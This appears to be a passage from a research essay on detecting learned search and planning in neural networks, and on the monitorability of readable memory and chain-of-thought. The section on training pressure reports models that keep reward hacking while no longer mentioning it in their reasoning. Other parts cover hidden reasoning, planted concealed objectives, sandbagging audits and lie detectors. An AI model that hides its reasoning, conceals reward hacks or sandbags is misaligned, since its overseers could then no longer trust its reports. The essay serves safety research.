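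However, the words are only part of what the model stores. Every written token also has vectors in each layer, which the model can use when it processes later tokens. The transformer that found paths in trees, for example, stored pieces of path at the positions of commas. A language model could similarly use the positions of a harmless sentence to store something the sentence doesn't mention. The values decoded from a graph network trained on hints are also only part of what that network stores.

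A model may also not need to write out its reasoning at all. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two properties that bear on how much a monitor can learn: how well a model solves problems without written reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning contains when asked to. It calls both imperfect proxies for monitorability.

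The ability to reason without writing improved as base models got better at predicting text. The usual measure of prediction is perplexity,

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i\Big) ,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*-th token of a test text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity went with better unwritten reasoning, and some changes of architecture improved it as well. draganover collected further evidence of the correlation and argues that all leading developers should publish the relationship for their own models.

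This can happen without anyone aiming for hidden reasoning, since the basic goal of pretraining is to lower perplexity. The same could happen in a DNC if its controller were enlarged. A controller that could hold a whole route in its hidden state would depend less on writing the route to memory, so an inspector would find less there even though the network had become better at the task.

Evidence on the second property has changed within a year. In March 2026, OpenAI found that models had surprisingly little control over their written reasoning, which suggested that they might be unable to disguise it. Control increased with model size but decreased with more post-training. The November study found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase control. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control than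 any current model, and that nobody had noticed because the model came out before the benchmark that measures it.

### Training pressure on a readable memory

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes, analyses a small run in which training put direct pressure on the contents of this memory, the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model. The analysis concerned reward hacks, which earn a high score in a way the developers did not intend.

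During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that indicate reward hacking became 26 percent more frequent. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. If the number of hacks also rose by 26 percent, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that reward hacking was declining.

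In a comparable control run, training had no access to the reasoning, and the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. The pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning hacks in the other run, although we can't estimate from one small run and one comparison how large the effect would be in other models.

The result doesn't depend on the memory being made of words. Suppose that training minimizes

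$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{memory}} ,$$

where the second term penalizes something an inspector could read in the memory. The network can reduce this term by changing its behaviour. It can also keep the behaviour and stop recording it, provided that it has somewhere else to hold the information. A DNC has its controller's hidden state, and a graph network has the part of each node's state that the decoder ignores. If the behaviour lowers the task loss, the second solution scores better.

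Hints also put pressure on a readable memory, since they reward the network when that memory shows the right values. The networks with premature floods matched the hints completely, but their fault developed in hidden states that the hints didn't cover. The readable state can therefore differ from the actual state just because training checks only the readable one.

Developers can reduce the risk by keeping the memory out of the training objective. They should also avoid repeatedly choosing among trained networks by how good the memory looks, because that also selects for good-looking memory, only more slowly. A discrete network that has to pass everything through states a person has checked is better protected, since it has no second channel. Inspectors of any other design need a measure of behaviour that doesn't rely on the memory. Google could detect the silent hacks because it also examined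 the solutions.

Training pressure can improve a readable memory as well. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for reasoning that is informative about their own output. For a problem *X*, written reasoning *C* and output *Y*, one can express this as the mutual information

$$I(C;Y \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, C) ,$$

where *H* measures uncertainty in bits. If the output is uncertain by 3 bits before one reads the reasoning and by 1 bit afterward, the reasoning provides 2 bits. The method needs no labels and no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular monitor.

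They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, one through compression, one through training against a monitor, and one through training on synthetic documents. Monitoring improved in all three. In models with undamaged reasoning, the method helped monitors and probes predict unsafe answers. Mutual information doesn't distinguish plain English from a private code that predicts the output equally well, so a developer who used this reward would still have to check that people can understand the text.

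## Deciding whether an unfamiliar network searches

Researchers chose the Sokoban network and the chess transformer because they already suspected that both planned. An inspector who receives an unfamiliar network has no such suspicion and needs tests that can also show that a network doesn't search. But people disagree about what the tests should look for, and every available test can give the wrong result, even on simple systems whose workings we know.

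### What would count as search

NicholasKees and janus argue that learned search may look quite different from the algorithms that nearly everyone calls search, such as Monte Carlo tree search. They treat a process that finds one solution among $2^N$ candidates as doing $N$ bits of optimization, and ask where the bits come from. Scoring candidates one by one is only one source. Chess masters group pieces into familiar patterns, which leaves far fewer possibilities to consider. They can also look for threats, because any good plan has to deal with them. A network that worked this way would compare threats, and an inspector looking for candidate moves would find none.

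The four-node graph has four routes from S to C, so choosing one takes two bits. If a network never leaves S by the longer edge, that rule eliminates two routes and supplies one bit. Comparing the two remaining routes supplies the other bit, so the network is half heuristic and half search. Narrowing the options isn't enough to count as search, though. NicholasKees and janus point out that an image classifier also reduces a vast range of inputs to one label, and that this doesn't seem to be the kind of optimization that worries people.

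*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a post from a research training programme, predicts that networks will normally be "a messy stack of heuristics" with some search-like abilities. It compares them to a chess grandmaster who has one second to move. The grandmaster has no time for a tree search, but years of explicit search have shaped the heuristics that produce the move. On this view, search increases gradually, with no threshold at which a network starts to search. The post also warns that the usual definition may be too broad if read literally, since an attention layer, which scans many inputs and reweights them, might technically qualify.

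Their argument depends on the architecture. They expect heuristics to be a better use of the space than a repeated search step, because the layers of a feedforward network don't share weights. They predict that networks trained on the knapsack problem or on mazes will not learn an iterative procedure. A commenter objected that a network with enough layers should learn dynamic programming for knapsack, and an author replied that this finding would change their view "quite a bit".

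The evidence since then is mixed. The transformer that climbs trees repeats the same step in successive layers, contrary to the prediction, but it also relies on a heuristic about leaves. Hanna and Ameisen found that language models don't use one circuit for all planning tasks, and describe the models' planning abilities as piecemeal. The argument against clean search is much weaker for networks with explicit memory. The ten-connection circuit for Bellman–Ford is about as clean as a learned procedure can be. DNCs and graph networks apply one learned update repeatedly, and the post itself says that its arguments would need rethinking for more recurrent architectures.

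Because mixtures are possible, a yes or no alone is not very useful. An inspector should report which candidates the network compares, how it compares them and on which inputs.

### Five tests on three known systems

Three route finders show how the tests can go wrong: a lookup table that stores a complete route for every training graph, a heuristic that always takes the shortest edge to an unvisited node, and a searcher that runs Bellman–Ford.

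| Test | Lookup table | Heuristic | Searcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow more computing steps | No change | Improves on long routes | Improves until the search is complete, unless training fixed the time of the answer |
| Use rare inputs on which heuristics should fail | Fails on any new graph | Fails where the rule breaks down | Succeeds, if it has enough time and the expected objective |
| Probe for future states | Succeeds once it has retrieved a route | Succeeds where the input makes the route predictable | Succeeds, if the plan has a format the probe can read |
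| Edit the suspected plan | Behaviour changes | Little effect before the next step | Behaviour changes, unless the network plans again |
| Look for parts that evaluate options | None | Compares single edges only | Compares the costs of partial routes |

The lookup table is the easiest to rule out. With 20 nodes, there are $2^{190}$ (about $10^{57}$) ways to choose which pairs have an edge. A network that handles random graphs of this size can't have stored them all. Heuristics are much harder to rule out, because nobody can list every rule a network might have learned.

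### More steps and unusual inputs

An accuracy-by-steps curve, like those plotted for DNCs, can mislead about whether a network searches. The heuristic follows one edge per step, so it completes more routes when it has more steps, although it never compares two routes. Conversely, a DNC that learned to answer after about ten planning steps does worse with extra steps, even if it searches during those ten.

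The test on unusual inputs can use the four-node graph with the length of B–A raised from 2 to 3.5. The shortest route is then S–A–C, with a length of 5, but the heuristic still returns S–B–A–C, with a length of 5.5. The correct first step changes even though the changed edge doesn't touch S, so a network that responds correctly must have taken account of something beyond the edges at S.

The Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test uses a similar idea to test reinforcement learning agents. According to *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023), it is based on experiments that neuroscientists use on rodents and people. An agent first learns a task. The reward then changes in one area, and the agent trains on the new task without revisiting the whole environment. An agent that uses a model of its environment should still adapt its behaviour everywhere.

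*The LoCA Regret* (2020) applied the test to MuZero, a DeepMind agent that chooses its moves by tree search. MuZero did much better than a simple method without a model but fell well short of ideal behaviour, even though the task was easy. The paper suggests that the shortfall came from how MuZero learned its model. An inspector who didn't know MuZero's design might have concluded that it didn't plan.

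A network can also pass such tests without running a clean search. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* gives the example of AlphaGo Zero's network, which plays Go at an Elo rating of 3,055 without its tree search, above the best human players. The paper doesn't count this as evidence of internal search, because the network might simulate moves or might just have excellent heuristics. Testers who pick positions that seem to need search are guessing what heuristics can't solve. Jenner and colleagues made a better-informed guess by choosing chess puzzles that a weaker network had failed to solve.

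### Decoding and editing a plan

A successful probe for future states shows that the future is predictable from the network's activations, which can be true even if the network doesn't search. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026) trained a recurrent network to find food and water in a 96 by 96 grid world with predators. The paper decodes the agent's position at least 50 to 100 steps ahead from the network's hidden state and calls this a strong indicator of planning.

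An agent that walks straight towards a remembered food patch also has a predictable position 50 steps later. Training required this network to track its current position, which makes the decoder's task easier. The decoder would be evidence of planning only if it predicted the future position better than a decoder given only the agent's current position, its heading and the patches it has visited. Simmons-Edler and colleagues say that behaviour alone can hardly distinguish planning from a simple heuristic, and suggest that whether a network plans may not be a yes-or-no question.

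Probing ordinary text is a useful control. Before looking for rhymes, Ma and Rui trained probes to predict later words in general text. Accuracy fell with distance, and at eight tokens ahead it was no better than guessing from word frequencies, so their probes don't find a "plan" in just any text. Their later experiments showed, however, that a rhyme can be decodable and still play no part in the output.

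Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, combine decoding with editing. Their two conditions for planning resemble those of Hanna and Ameisen, but they specify the edit. Subtracting a feature that points to a later token must remove that token from the output and change both the next token and at least one in between.

Nainani and colleagues also allow a verdict of "can't say", for instance when the later token already appears in the prompt or the edit makes the output nonsensical.

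By these criteria, the small model Gemma-2-2B improvised its answer to the "grab it" couplet, while Claude 3.5 Haiku planned its answer. On programming tasks, Gemma sometimes planned and sometimes improvised. In one case, a feature for the "1" in a sorting instruction was active before the model wrote the preceding comma, and suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma. The criteria don't require the model to compare anything, so the lookup table would pass too. It retrieves a whole route at the start, and overwriting that route changes every later step.

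An edit can also produce a word that looks planned without changing a plan. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested rhyme planning in four small open models by suppressing features for the natural rhyme and injecting one for another word. Of 444 combinations of prompt and injected word, 247 had a detectable effect, and in all of them the effective position was the last token before the rhyme. He then made the edit at the line break and let the model write the whole line. In 703 of 720 samples, the edit pushed the injected word directly into the next output, making it the first word of the line, and the rhyme at the end stayed the same.

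Jacopin doesn't claim that this refutes the result for Claude. His models were far smaller, and his way of choosing features favours those that write a word directly, so he could have missed a plan in another form. NicholasKees and janus describe the general problem that an experiment meant to test whether a network proposes candidates only tests whether it proposes them in a format the method can find.

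### Looking for the comparison

The strongest evidence of search would be a rejected candidate whose evaluation affects the choice. In a network that runs Bellman–Ford on the original four-node graph, node A stores a distance of 4 after the first round, for the direct edge from S. In the second round, the network replaces this with 3, the distance through B. If an inspector lowers the 4 to 2.5 before the second round, the network keeps the direct edge, computes a distance of 3.5 for C, and returns S–A–C. An inspector could not make this edit in the lookup table or the heuristic, because neither stores a number for a losing partial route.

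The test requires the inspector to find the losing value, which may not exist as a single number. In *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, a talk given while he was starting to train the Sokoban network, Garriga-Alonso expected to find candidate plans with evaluations. Instead, the network compares routes square by square and doesn't score complete plans. An inspector who insisted on such a score would have wrongly rejected one of the best-documented planners. It is just as easy to wrongly accept a network that doesn't search, because any layer that compares options can look like an evaluator. The heuristic, for example, compares edge lengths.

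### What explicit memory adds to these tests

With explicit memory, the inspector knows where to look for losing candidates, and in a DNC the read weightings show when the network read each row. This makes the altered-edge test more informative than a comparison of outputs alone, which shows only that the edge mattered at some point. The inspector can run the network with B–A at 2 and again at 3.5, then find the first planning step at which the reads or the stored values differ, which is when the change first affected the network's use of its memory.

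The search may instead run in the controller's hidden state. If changing edge B–A changes the answer correctly, even though the network never reads that edge's row during planning, the controller probably computed the answer itself. Memory that goes unused during planning is therefore no evidence against search.

An orderly memory doesn't show whether a network searches. A DNC's reads are just as orderly when it only follows a given route. A network that searches over constraints could store something unexpected, such as the fact that every route to C must end with A–C or B–C, and a probe for partial routes would miss it.

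An inspector can narrow down the possibilities by clearing the controller's hidden state after every planning step. If the network still solves its problems, it can't be carrying a search from step to step in that state. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi used such resets on graph networks for a different purpose. Failure after a reset is harder to interpret, because the reset may only have erased the controller's record of its place in the task.

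### Planted planners and error rates

Testers can measure how often a test is wrong by trying it on networks whose workings they already know. Nobody seems to have published false-positive or false-negative rates for any of the five tests for search.

Researchers can test methods for detecting search on networks whose workings are already known. *Tracr* (2023) presents a tool that compiles a human-readable program into the weights of a transformer. Unlike ordinary trained networks, these compiled networks have mostly zero weights, so *InterpBench* (2024) offers transformers that contain a known circuit but have more realistic weights and activations. Other networks are designed to search, such as TreeQN, an agent that Hubinger and colleagues cite in *Risks from Learned Optimization* and that runs a tree search over learned representations. Garriga-Alonso also built toy models with planted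 rewards to see whether probes could find the rewards. The first models were so easy that he came to consider them unrealistic.

Networks that certainly don't search are harder to obtain by training, since a network that plays badly may still be searching badly. Compiling an algorithm into a graph network's weights could avoid this problem. Saldyt and Kambhampati did this with Bellman–Ford, and one could try to compile the cheapest-edge rule into the same architecture to get a network that doesn't search. An inspector would then receive unlabeled networks of both kinds. As with floods, the inspector would have to judge 59 non-searchers without a false alarm to bring the upper limit on the false-alarm rate down to 5 percent.

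In the closest existing experiment, *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026), a group of AI agents received the trained Sokoban network and were asked whether it formed internal plans. The agents had no internet access and didn't receive the findings of Bush and colleagues. Du and Chung had divided those findings into 11 parts, and the agents recovered 75.8 percent of the parts on average over three runs. They did better at probing than at interventions or at describing how plans form, and they missed that the network plans from both ends.

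The original paper may have been in the underlying models' training data, but other research systems built on the same models recovered at most 19.2 percent, so recall alone doesn't explain the result. A more serious limitation is that the task included only one network, which does plan, and the question suggested that it did, so the experiment can't show how often the agents would have reported a plan in a network without one.

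Blind tests for planted objectives are more developed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an exercise by Marks and colleagues in which one team trained a language model to exploit known biases in its reward and to conceal this. Several other teams identified the objective, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to them failed. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports a similar exercise on models that deliberately underperform. The exercise covered ten models and one team of inspectors, too few for quantitative guarantees. Several methods looked promising only after the inspectors had learned which models were underperforming, and the paper warns that this is not strong evidence of how well the methods would do in a blind test.

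Error rates do exist for a related problem, detecting when a model lies about a hidden goal. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested three detectors on this problem, with thresholds set to flag at most 2 percent of honest answers, and they caught a median of 39 to 43 percent of the lies. If one answer in a hundred were a lie, a detector that caught 40 percent of lies and flagged 2 percent of honest answers would flag about 40 lies and 198 honest answers in every 10,000, so only about one alarm in six would be correct. These rates don't carry over to search, but if few networks searched, most alarms from a test for search could also be false.

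### From a plan to its objective

Finding a plan doesn't settle what the plan is for. On the original four-node graph, S–B–A–C has the lowest total length. It is also the route whose longest single edge is shortest, which might suit a vehicle with a small battery that recharges at every stop. A network could search for such routes with the update

$$x_i \leftarrow \min\Big(x_i,\ \min_j \max\big(x_j, e_{ji}\big)\Big) .$$

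It would produce the same plan as a network running Bellman–Ford. If B–A were raised to 3.5, it would still return S–B–A–C, as the cheapest-edge heuristic does. A tester who assumed that the goal was the lowest total length would wrongly conclude that this network doesn't search, because it searches for a different goal.

Readable memory would resolve the confusion. On the altered graph, this network stores 3.5 at both A and C, while Bellman–Ford stores 4 and 5. The stored values show what the network minimizes if the inspector can decode them and confirm their role by editing them.

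Researchers have made little progress on finding objectives in less tidy networks. *High level interpretability* treats this as a separate problem and argues that behaviour can't determine what a system's objective is, partly because the system might behave well only to hide its real one. *Trying to isolate objectives* describes an early attempt to find an objective inside a reinforcement learning model, and says that much of its own approach wasn't thought out well enough.

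The Sokoban network is the best-understood example of a planner that nobody designed. In their slides, Taufeeque and colleagues aim to tell reliably whether a network is an optimizer and what its true goal is. In their paper, they conclude that this network is an optimizer, but they only partly identify its goal. Their findings about the goal include that the path channels do not account for the penalty on each step.

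This evidence covers what the plans grow towards, what blocks them and one missing term of the reward, but not the complete objective. For example, training gave a reward of 1 for each box on a target and another 10 for finishing the level, and nobody has distinguished planning to finish levels from planning to put boxes on targets. The positions of the targets come from the board, so they are easy to find in the hidden state. The tendency to plan towards targets is in the weights of the encoder, which start pieces of plan beside them. An inspector could therefore see where a plan leads by reading the hidden state, but would have to examine the weights to learn why the network plans towards targets.
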